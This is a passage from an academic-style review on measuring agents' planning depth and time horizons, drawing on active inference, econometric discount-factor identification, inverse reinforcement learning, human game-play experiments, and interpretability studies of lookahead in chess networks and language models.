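The short-sighted agent now usually waits, while the indifferent agent behaves as before. This comparison works only if an agent likes the reward equally at either step, but active inference allows preferences to differ between steps. An agent that planned three steps ahead but had a log preference of 3 for the reward at step 2 and 0 for it at step 3 would behave like the short-sighted agent in both versions.

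When every outcome is certain, an agent that plans two steps makes the same choices as one that plans three steps but has no preference about the last. Their choices can differ under uncertainty, because the three-step planner still favors plans that would teach it something at step 3, while the two-step planner does not. An experimenter could therefore look for curiosity about a step at which the agent shows no preference.

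### Five agents that wait equally often

The original three-step agent, which has a log preference of 3 for the large reward, waits with probability 0.88. Suppose we instead observe an agent that waits with probability 0.81. Every agent in the table waits with that probability.

| Agent | Planning depth | Difference from the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discounter | 3 | Discount factor of 0.9 |
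| Lukewarm agent | 3 | Log preference of 2.43 for the large reward |
| Erratic agent | 3 | Precision of 0.72 instead of 1 |
| Doubter | 3 | Believes that the large reward has a 58% chance of arriving |
| Stepwise agent | 2 | Log preference of 2.43 for still waiting at step 2 |

Precision here multiplies the scores of both plans before the softmax, so lower precision makes choices more random. The doubter waits this often while putting the chance at only 58% because the risk term in expected free energy gives a plan some credit for having an uncertain outcome. An agent that simply averaged its rewards would have to put the chance at 81% to wait as often.

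Doubt and discounting are especially easy to confuse. Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, point out that the discount factor multiplies the agent's expectation of future reward, so lowering either can have the same effect. In their simulations, a delayed reward lies several steps away, and at each step the agent either moves closer or ends up with nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 that expects to move closer with probability 0.99 multiplies the reward by 0.594 per step. Swapping the two values gives the same product, so an agent with the swapped values would make the same choice between any immediate reward and any delayed one.

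One of the simulated agents hardly discounted (γ = 0.99) but believed it had only a 55% chance of surviving each step, when the true chance was 99%. It chose the delayed reward about 30% of the time, and an observer who assumed its beliefs were accurate would have concluded that it discounted steeply. Burk and Averbeck suggest that people may bring such beliefs into the laboratory if they have adapted to less predictable surroundings. Telling participants the true odds may not change these beliefs.

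### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, a result in statistics that goes back to Abraham Wald, explains why this kind of confusion is so common. In decision theory, a loss function measures how bad each action is in each possible state of the world, and a decision rule gives an action for each possible observation. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem shows that under broad conditions, every admissible rule is the best possible rule under some prior beliefs, or a limit of such rules.

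Active inference researchers often put this more generally. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues write in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (2015) that any behavior a loss function can describe is optimal under some prior beliefs. In *Variational Free Energy and Economics Optimizing With Biases and Bounded Rationality* (2020), Henriksen describes the result as a duality between priors and loss functions.

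The duality arises because an agent weighs each loss by its probability, so only the product affects the choice. Suppose one hiker thinks rain has a 20% chance and considers getting soaked ten times as bad as carrying a raincoat for nothing. Another thinks the chance is 50% but considers getting soaked only 2.5 times as bad. For the first, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 without the raincoat and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 with it. For the second, the expected losses are 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In both cases, the expected loss is 2.5 times as large without the raincoat. If the hikers trust the forecast equally, each new forecast changes both ratios by the same factor, so they take their raincoats on the same days.

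In active inference, preferences are prior probabilities, so both halves of the trade-off belong to the same generative model. If a modeler can adjust the whole model, a good fit is weak evidence of how far the agent plans. Henriksen accepts that the theorem makes many statements unfalsifiable and uses it mainly to challenge loose claims that people's choices are irrational.

But the theorem guarantees only that some priors will fit. Those priors may not fit when the task changes, so a hypothesis that keeps an agent's priors fixed across several tasks can fail. We could tell the hikers apart by asking them to bet on the weather, since getting soaked would then be irrelevant.

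### Impulsive choices with different causes

Schwartenbeck and colleagues apply this reasoning to addiction. Their version of the offer game that Pezzulo and colleagues simulated lasts four or eight turns, with a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and a large one of 80 pence. While the player waits, the small offer becomes more likely to disappear and the large one less likely to arrive. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fitted an active inference model to people's choices in this game and found that those with higher prior precision, meaning more initial confidence that their plan would succeed, waited longer.

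In simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, agents accepted the small offer early for two reasons. Agents with low prior precision did so because they chose more randomly and had little confidence in waiting. Agents with normal precision did so if they believed that the offer was likely to disappear. As hypotheses for later experiments, the researchers link low precision with addiction and the pessimistic belief with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Neither low precision nor the pessimistic belief makes the agent plan fewer steps.

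The simulated agents were nearly identical, but those with low precision varied more in when they accepted. The full distribution of choices can therefore distinguish causes that produce similar averages.

In *Impulsivity and Active Inference*, Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2019) simulated a forager that has to decide when to leave a patch where food is running out, and varied how far ahead it planned. The forager became impulsive when they made its planning shallower, but also when they weakened its ability to retain information or increased the value of immediate rewards relative to delayed ones. Impulsive behavior alone is therefore not enough to show that an agent's planning is shallow.

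### Discount factors in economics

Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades, using dynamic discrete choice models. These models describe decisions such as when to replace a machine or when to retire from work. Each option gives some utility now and affects which situation the person will face next, so its value is its present utility plus discounted future utility. Each option also gets a random shock that the economist cannot observe. Under a standard assumption about the shocks, the probability of each choice is a softmax of the options' values without the shocks, much as in active inference.

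Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that knowing the exact probability of every choice in every situation is not enough to find the discount factor. For any discount factor, any distribution of the shocks and any utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options reproduces the observed choices. Assuming a known final date does not solve the problem.

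One consequence, credited to the economist Charles Manski, is that every forward-looking model of this kind has a static counterpart that ignores the future and fits the data equally well. In the waiting task, the static counterpart of the original three-step agent gets a utility of 3 from the act of waiting. Active inference usually attaches preferences to outcomes instead of actions, which rules out some static counterparts, but not this one if "still waiting" counts as an outcome.

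To test whether people plan ahead, economists look for something that changes a person's future prospects but not the immediate payoff of an option. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) gives an example from US drug insurance. Patients paid 25% of their additional costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100% up to $5,726. A prescription therefore costs a patient the same today whether they have spent $2,000 or $2,400 so far. Patients who buy less as they approach the $2,510 threshold late in the year are presumably looking ahead, because a patient who ignored the future would cut back only after crossing it.

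Economists call the assumption that the present utility is the same in both situations an exclusion restriction. Many had taken it to be enough to identify the discount factor, but Abbring and Daljord show that it is not. The restriction leads to an equation of the form

observed change in choices = β × D(β),

where the observed change is a difference in the log odds of choosing an option, and β is the discount factor. D(β) is the difference in the value of what comes next, which depends on β because the next period has a future of its own. The equation can have several solutions, since a person who cares little about a large future difference may respond just as much as one who cares a lot about a small difference.

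In one of their numerical examples, the same choices fit discount factors (β) of 0.34 and 0.95. By the usual formula, 1/(1 − β), these correspond to effective horizons of about 1.5 and 20 periods. A person whose choices don't respond at all to future prospects may still care about the future, because D(β) can sometimes be zero when β is positive.

Abbring and Daljord prove that the number of solutions is finite if we rule out discount factors very close to 1. There is only one solution when the reference option erases the effects of earlier choices. In the classic case, a manager named Harold Zurcher had to decide when to replace bus engines. A new engine sets the mileage back to zero, so the future after a replacement does not depend on how worn the old engine was, and the equation becomes a simple proportion. Even here, we have to assume that a bus costs the same to run at two different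 mileages, which Abbring and Daljord consider questionable.

Magnac and Thesmar had already obtained a single discount factor from a stronger restriction. It requires two situations in which a particular comparison between sequences of choices has the same value, and Abbring and Daljord object that this is hard to interpret or check. In the example above, the restriction would give a discount factor of 0.31, which differs from both of the other answers. The result depends on which restriction the economist imposes as well as on the data.

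Assumptions about utility and randomness can also help identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord note that Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) obtained a single discount factor by assuming a specific form for utility. But they cite work by Norets and Tang showing that such results depend on knowing how the random shocks behave. With almost no assumptions about the shocks, every discount factor fits again. Exclusion restrictions make the model testable because some patterns of choice contradict them, whereas the unrestricted model can fit any pattern.

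### Inferring rewards when the horizon is unknown

The corresponding problem in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. Many different reward functions usually fit the same behavior. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of both fields, an early method by Ng and Russell selected the reward function under which the expert's behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects a single reward function but doesn't show that it is the expert's.

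Knowing the discount factor does not remove all of the freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's choices still determine the reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ(s) for each state. We can replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E is an average. The agent gains the potential of each state when it arrives and gives it up when it leaves, so the additions cancel over time.

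In the waiting task without discounting, giving a potential of 3 to "still waiting at step 2" moves the whole payoff from step 3 to step 2 but leaves the agent's choices the same. So even if we know exactly how an agent discounts, we can't tell from its choices in one environment when the outcomes it cares about occur, which is a direct obstacle to measuring its horizon of concern.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that we can recover the reward of an agent with softmax-like choices, up to an added constant, if we observe its behavior under the same reward either with two different discount factors or in environments that differ enough from each other. The constant doesn't affect which outcomes the agent prefers.

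This result assumes that we know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It studies several experts who share a reward function but have different unknown discount factors. For example, doctors might agree on what is good for a patient but differ in how quickly they wean patients off a ventilator. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, there may be no reward function that fits the experts' behavior, or there may be exactly one that fits but is wrong. The second case is worse because nothing in the fit reveals the mistake.

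Yao and colleagues found that in practice, with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so they could often identify both the reward and the discount factors. This depends largely on the experts sharing a reward. We can't begin by assuming that two agents have the same preferences if we want to know whether one cares about a more distant future than the other.

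The horizon that works best for learning a reward function may also differ from the expert's own. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that with limited data, a shorter horizon yields a reward function that generalizes better to new states. Its method learns the horizon and the reward function together, so a short fitted horizon could result from limited data rather than from how far ahead the expert plans.

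### Planning depth in a steering task

Most of this work measures horizons by discount factors, but similar problems arise with a fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent steers to keep a boat on a line. The penalty at each step is the square of its steering correction plus a weight q times the square of the boat's remaining distance from the line. The agent has a receding horizon, so it plans again after each correction.

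If the boat stays where it is without steering, an agent that plans one step ahead with weight q = 1.5 corrects 60% of the error, and so does an agent that plans two steps ahead with q = 1. This holds at every distance from the line, so more observations on the same water can't distinguish them. In a rough channel where an uncorrected error doubles at every step, the one-step agent leaves 80% of the error and the two-step agent leaves only 50%. Changing the environment therefore distinguishes the agents, provided their weights stay the same.

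In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) analyze a general version of this setup and work out when an agent's actions identify its objective and when further observations provide no new information. They also prove that all the objectives that fit the observed actions predict the same actions throughout the affine hull of the observed states, which for two states is the whole straight line through them. An observer may therefore predict an agent correctly in many new situations without knowing its objective.

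### Extracting a model from a capable agent

More encouragingly, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at enough multi-step goals, someone who can give it goals and watch its choices can reconstruct how its environment works.

The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities do not change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully, and its choices are not random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "find an engineer, then alert them", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, its choices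 then determine an estimate whose error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the estimate is within 0.10 when n = 51 and within 0.05 when n = 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, guaranteeing an estimate within 0.10 requires n = 101.

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on an outcome. Suppose a stiff door opens on 35% of pushes. We ask the agent either to raise its left hand and then have the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or to raise its right hand and then have it open more than k times. A perfect agent raises its right hand when k is 6 or less and its left hand when k is 7 or more, so we can read the 35% from the point where it switches, 7 out of 20.

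The guarantee does not hold for myopic agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove that its choices are consistent with any value between 0 and 1 for each transition probability. Such an agent therefore need not have learned a model of its environment.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about performance. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals.

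But the n in the theorem counts subgoals, not time steps, so it doesn't measure planning depth. The goal "eventually reach the far side of the maze" has a depth of 1 however large the maze is. Richens and colleagues also stress that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that had stored the right response to every goal would satisfy the theorem just as well as one that worked out each response.

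*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot fully observe their surroundings. The goals in the proof can require very little planning. After choosing the better bet with its first action, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

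Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two related problems. Planning derives behavior from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behavior and a model, and their theorem derives the model from behavior and a goal. Each requires two of the three, but someone watching an unfamiliar animal has only its behavior. An experimenter can set the goal for an agent that follows instructions, then use the theorem to check what the agent's choices reveal about its environment. This rules out some competing explanations, but it cannot show how far ahead the agent cares when nobody gives it a goal.

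### What a sound test has to change

The five agents that wait with probability 0.81 respond differently to four variations on the waiting task. In the first two columns of the table, both options are available at step 1. In the others, the agent again chooses between a small reward now and waiting. Here the stepwise agent has a log preference of 3 for the large reward as well as its preference for still waiting, and the doubter distrusts only delayed rewards.

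| Agent | Takes the small reward over nothing | Takes the large reward over the small one | Waits when delivery is guaranteed | Waits after learning that the large reward is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounter | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Lukewarm agent | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Erratic agent | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Doubter | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Stepwise agent | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

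No two rows are the same, so the four variations together distinguish all five agents. Choices between immediate rewards measure preference and randomness without involving the future. Guaranteeing delivery tests the agent's beliefs, but only if the agent believes the guarantee. Removing the large reward shows whether the agent is responding to the reward itself or to a preference for a step along the way. This test works only if the agent learns of the removal before it chooses and has no time to adjust its preferences by trial and error.

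Some of these differences are small. Reliably telling a probability of 0.67 from one of 0.73 takes several hundred choices, during which a real animal might get tired, lose its appetite or form a habit. An agent could also combine several of these traits, and the experimenter would then need to test more conditions, such as several delays and reward sizes.

If every outcome is certain, even these tests would not distinguish an agent that plans two steps ahead from one that plans three but has no preference about the third. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change how far the agent can plan, perhaps by giving it more time or a written list of what each option leads to. If a person then starts waiting for the large reward, shallow planning had probably held them back, unless the help also changed what they wanted. If they still take the small reward, they may not care about the large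 one, or they may not have used the help to look further ahead.

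## Measurements of planning depth in people and trained networks

Researchers who measure how far people plan usually control as much of the task as they can. They design a game with explicit rules, reward players for points, and compare the players' choices with those of computer planners that search different numbers of steps ahead. Because the rules define what counts as doing well, the researchers don't have to infer both a player's goals and planning depth from the same choices. They still have to assume that players understand the rules and care about the score. With a trained neural network, researchers can also change the computations inside it and see whether its next move changes.

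None of the studies of people in this section fits an active inference model to its data. Schwartenbeck and colleagues did fit one to people's choices in the offer game, but used it to estimate precision, not planning depth. The planners below try to collect points or win, and place no value on information for its own sake.

### Two or three flights ahead

In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* (2023), Steffen, Marković and colleagues asked 25 younger adults (average age 26) and 27 older adults (average age 69) to fly a spaceship around a ring of six planets. Some planets added fuel and others removed it. Each player completed 100 rounds of two or three steps. At each step, the player could move to the next planet clockwise or use more fuel to jump to a more distant one, which was set by a pattern the player had memorized. Jumps reached their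 target 90% of the time in some rounds and 50% in others, and otherwise ended on a neighboring planet. A player who looked only one step ahead could lose fuel, because a planet that added a lot of fuel might lead only to planets that removed it.

The researchers modeled each player as a mixture of three planners, with depths of one, two and three. Each planner calculates how much fuel it can expect to gain within its depth by moving or by jumping, and a softmax turns the difference into the probability of each choice. The model also allowed for random choices, a general preference for moving or jumping, and changing beliefs about how often jumps succeed. The researchers used only the first choice in each round because they assumed that people do most of their planning before it. They then averaged the three depths, weighted by their estimated probabilities, so the results are not whole numbers.

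Younger adults had an average planning depth of 2.1 and older adults 1.8. Older adults also chose more randomly. The difference in depth remained after the researchers accounted for working memory, processing speed and response time.

Both groups planned about 0.7 steps deeper when a round had three steps than when it had two. In two-step rounds most people planned fewer than two steps, although the same people planned two or more in three-step rounds. Steffen and colleagues infer that planning depth depends on how much effort people choose to make as well as on their ability.

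Some of that increase may come from the method, however. The model's prior gives the three depths equal probability, so their average is 2 before any choices are observed. In two-step rounds, where a depth of three is impossible, the prior average is presumably 1.5. A player whose choices carried no information about depth would therefore appear to plan half a step deeper in the longer rounds. This is less of a worry because the researchers tested their method on simulated players and recovered the true depths accurately.

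They also acknowledge that a player who misremembers the jump pattern but plans all three steps can make the same choices as one who remembers it perfectly and plans fewer. The model assumes that everyone knows the rules, but older adults may have had a less accurate picture of the task.

### Ignoring unlikely outcomes

A planner can also save effort by considering fewer possibilities at each step. Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, using a revised version of the space game that 57 younger and 50 older adults played online. Every round now had three steps. A move has one possible outcome and a jump has three, so planning a full round means considering 4³ = 64 branches. Ignoring the less likely outcomes of each jump leaves only 2³ = 8. In simulations, this shortcut did not reduce performance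 when jumps were reliable. When jumps succeeded only half the time, it still achieved 89% of the best possible performance, on a scale where random play counts as zero.

The researchers compared four models, with and without this pruning and with and without probability discounting, which reduces the value of an uncertain reward. They multiplied the value of jumping by

1 / (1 + κ(1 − p)/p),

where p is the probability that the jump reaches its target and κ measures how steeply the player discounts. When κ is 1, this expression equals p, so a player who has pruned the other outcomes simply weights the main one by its probability. Larger values of κ mean that the player avoids uncertain gains more than the odds justify. The table shows how much an uncertain gain of 100 points is worth at the average κ of each group.

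| Chance of success | Weighted by probability (κ = 1) | Younger adults (κ ≈ 3) | Older adults (κ ≈ 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 75 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 6 |

Both pruning models fit people's choices much better than the models that considered every branch. The model with pruning and discounting fit best, but after a penalty for its extra parameter it was only about as good as pruning alone. It gave average depths of about 2.2 steps for younger adults and 1.5 for older adults. Every round had three steps, so a player whose choices gave no information about depth would have an estimated depth of 2. The older adults' estimate is well below that, so it is more convincing evidence of shallow planning than the 1.8 in the earlier experiment.

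It could still partly reflect discounting of delayed rewards. Sass and colleagues assumed that players weighted fuel equally at every step, because the data were not enough to estimate both planning depth and a discount factor for delay. All the models also fit older adults' choices less well, perhaps because some older adults used a strategy that none of the models included.

### Adjusting depth to the problem

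The space game has at most three steps, so it can't measure a planning depth greater than three. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, used problems that required more steps. On a phone screen, players had 60 seconds to collect every gem in a grid by tracing a path that didn't pass through any point twice. They could undo part of a path and try again. The researchers recruited 160 people online and analyzed the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems.

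They compared these players with eight planners. A planner of depth *n* finds the shortest path that collects *n* gems, follows it, and then plans again from where it ends. A planner of depth 1 always goes to the nearest gem, which is enough in some grids but gets it stuck in others, where the nearest gem lies in a dead end and has to be collected last. The researchers defined the required depth of a problem as the smallest *n* that gives the planner any chance of solving it, and this ranged from 1 to 8.

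The researchers ran each planner 500 times on every problem and compared the number of gems it collected with the number people collected before they first turned back. For each of the eight required depths, the planner with exactly that depth was most often the best fit. A planner that adjusted its depth to each problem also matched people better than any planner with a fixed depth. Players could not know the required depth in advance, so they may have judged the difficulty at a glance, or started with a shallow plan and extended it until it worked.

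Someone who solved the problem by another method could still match the planner of the required depth simply because both succeeded. Planners below that depth always fail, and deeper ones may fail too, since the shortest path through six gems can differ from the shortest path through five. A control analysis also weakens the result somewhat. Planners that sometimes moved at random fit people's choices better than the original ones, but among these noisy planners, the adaptive one could no longer be distinguished from one with a fixed depth of eight.

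### Experts and beginners

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a grid of four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. Their model of a player gives each position a quick score by counting patterns such as three in a row. It then explores possible continuations, always extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, and drops moves that look poor. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random errors to the scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best line that the model has found when it stops, and it includes the opponent's moves. A depth of six therefore means three moves by each player.

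After fitting the model to 40 people, the researchers could predict 41% of the moves they had held back for testing. They then followed 30 people over five sessions. Estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, or one step in all, and players had fewer lapses of attention. Their ratings improved by 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. By the model's estimate, about 36 of these points came from deeper planning and 46 from better attention. Players moved faster in later sessions, so they weren't planning deeper by taking longer. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 people who had played at least 100 games in a phone app.

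In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, and the limit changed at random from game to game. They planned deeper when they had more time. This is evidence that the estimate tracks something about planning, because the limits were assigned at random and so differences in skill or preference between people can't explain the result. But players did not win more often with the longer limits, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

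The model's estimates for individual players were mostly between four and six steps, more than players themselves reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues advise caution about these numbers because the model plans the first few moves fairly definitely but later ones only loosely, and because it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates, and researchers cannot tell from choices alone when people stop searching. Estimated depth increased with practice whichever stopping rule the researchers used, so that finding is more reliable than the estimates themselves.

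Estimates for chess vary even more between studies. Eluchans and colleagues cite classic work in which top players looked ahead 3.6 to 5.4 moves on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

People seem to plan much less deeply in games they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play each other in tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variations on it, with each person playing a given game only once. A model that looks one move ahead predicted their 9,892 moves better than either a model that searches about five moves deep or random play. It fit the moves best in 37 of the 41 games. One of the exceptions was tic-tac-toe, which most players already knew. Deeper models did about as well as the one-step model near the end of a game, when there were fewer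 moves to consider.

The five-move model also scores positions in a more sophisticated way, so its poor fit may not be due to its depth. But Collins and colleagues separated these two factors in another experiment, in which 238 people judged how fair a game would be before anyone had played it. Increasing only the depth of the model's search made it worse at predicting their judgments.

The five sets of results are hard to put on one scale because a "step" means something different in each game.

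| Study | What counts as a step | Planner | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steffen and colleagues | One flight | Considers every outcome | 2.1 (younger), 1.8 (older) |
| Sass and colleagues | One flight | Ignores unlikely outcomes | 2.2 (younger), 1.5 (older) |
| Eluchans and colleagues | Reaching one gem | Finds the shortest path through the next gems | 1 to 8, depending on the problem |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | One move by either player | Extends the most promising line of play | 4 to 6 |
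| Collins and colleagues | One move by either player | Scores the result of each possible move | 1 |

Planning depth changed with the length of the round, the difficulty of the maze, the time available and the amount of practice, so it makes little sense to speak of a person's depth without naming the task.

### A few moves and a few decades

These depths cover far less time than the decades that Levin says humans can anticipate. Six moves at 20 seconds each take two minutes. If planning depth measured how far people care, the players in these experiments would care about almost nothing beyond the next few minutes.

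The experiments show that people can care about outcomes beyond their planning depth. The first space game was part of a session of two hours or more, and participants could earn up to €10 on top of their basic payment if they scored well. Fuel also carried over from one round to the next. Someone who planned two flights at a time was presumably doing so partly for a bonus that depended on the whole session, many rounds beyond the last flight in the plan. The score at each step connected the plan to that bonus.

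The same person might also be saving for retirement. People probably pursue such projects in much coarser steps, like finishing a degree or paying off a house, and two or three of those steps could cover decades. None of these studies measured that kind of planning. They estimated how many steps people evaluate within a particular game, and their designs limited that number, whether to three flights or eight gems.

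### Lookahead inside game-playing networks

A neural network can learn to look ahead without being programmed to search. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines a search algorithm with a "policy network" that suggests moves. The policy network receives a single position and gives every legal move a probability, without trying any out. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for signs that the network nevertheless considers future moves. The study extended work by Jenner and colleagues, who had found such signs for the third move of a sequence.

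Cruz used thousands of chess puzzles with one winning first move and a known best continuation. Cruz trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a future move from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the network may not use it. Cruz therefore also used activation patching, which copies part of the network's activity on one position into its processing of a nearly identical position with a different best move. If this makes the correct move less likely, the network was using information stored in that part.

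Patching the squares where the third and fifth moves in a sequence would land often affected the network's choice of move. (The count includes both sides' moves, so the fifth move is the player's third.) The evidence was weaker for the seventh move, which Cruz considers close to the network's limit. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but patching did not show that these directly affected the choice. The network seemed to consider alternatives too. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one winning sequence, the network often switched to another.

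The network does not usually plan seven moves ahead. The puzzles came from a set that the network could solve but weaker networks found difficult, so they were especially likely to require lookahead. Even among these puzzles, the effect of the fifth move was strong for some patterns of play and barely visible for others.

Internal lookahead does not always determine the move either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether the lookahead fails there or something overrides it. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override the lookahead. In such cases, an observer who saw only the final move would underestimate how far ahead the network had looked.

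*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports internal plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. The researchers could read plans from its internal activity, and when they altered a plan, the agent's behavior changed. The agent also performed better with more computing time. Its method resembled a search that runs forward from the present and backward from the goal at the same time. We therefore can't conclude from an agent's training method alone that its planning depth is zero.

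### Lookahead inside language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but they may prepare for later words. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls this "latent planning" and points out that tests of a model's output cannot detect it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes two conditions for latent planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also influence the words before it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the second condition is not met. A similar test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) removes an internal feature linked to a future word and checks how the text changes.

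Hanna and Ameisen applied their conditions to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose "an" over the more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features that represented "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, making these features five times as strong made the correct article much more likely.

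Here the model plans only one word past the next. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, because a good second line leads up to its final word. The larger Qwen-3 models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it in advance, but they seldom chose the earlier words of the line to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, which represented the word "rabbit" after a line ending in "grab it" and then wrote a line that led naturally to that word. Latent planning increased with size even among the Qwen-3 models, so results for a 14-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to the limits of the largest models.

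In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measure lookahead without choosing a particular word to look for. They compress a model's internal activity into a small set of codes, then calculate the mutual information between the codes for the text so far and those for later text. This is how much knowing the earlier codes reduces uncertainty about the later ones. If the current code helps predict activity many tokens later, the model may be preparing for what comes next.

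The model's activity mostly carried information about the next token when the text followed simple grammatical rules, but it also carried information about later steps when the model had to find a path through a network of points. In that task, it also preserved some information about correct paths the model did not take. Training a model to predict several tokens at once made it slightly less short-sighted.

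Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use these numbers only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. One reason for such caution is that a model's later outputs can be easy to predict from its present state even when it needs no plan to produce them. Hanna and Ameisen mention the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

### When written lookahead does not affect the move

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer an easy way to measure how far ahead they plan. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tried this with the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used. They held a tournament among 27 language models and analyzed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full traces were available. They used another language model to turn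 each trace into a tree of the moves and replies mentioned in it.

The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across the models, with a mean of 1.78. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers accounted for this, models that looked further ahead had no additional advantage.

They then asked whether the deeper parts of a tree influenced the choice. They gave each position *s* a value

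V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γV(next),

where *h(s)* is a quick score based on patterns on the board and V(next) is the value after the best next move in the tree for whoever is to play. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later position counts. Suppose move A has a quick score of 3 but a strong reply reduces it to −2, while move B scores 1 both before and after the reply. The value of A is then 3(1 − γ) − 2γ = 3 − 5γ, and the value of B is 1. A player with γ above 0.4 prefers B, and one with a lower γ prefers A.

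The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every language model analyzed. The language models wrote about later moves but chose as if they had scored only the position after their own next move. When a short-sighted model and a full-tree model of their choices made different predictions and only one was right, the short-sighted model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. By contrast, in the earlier study of human players, a model with tree search predicted their choices better than one without it.

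An experiment on three of the language models supported this result. The researchers deleted parts of a trace, had the model choose again, and counted how often its move changed.

| Deleted from the reasoning | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Same, but keeping text about the move's immediate effects | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
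| Same, but also keeping text about later moves | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Deleting all discussion of the chosen move from the written reasoning often changed the move chosen, so the reasoning clearly affected the choice. Restoring the discussion of immediate effects was almost enough to bring the original choice back, but restoring the deeper lookahead made little difference.

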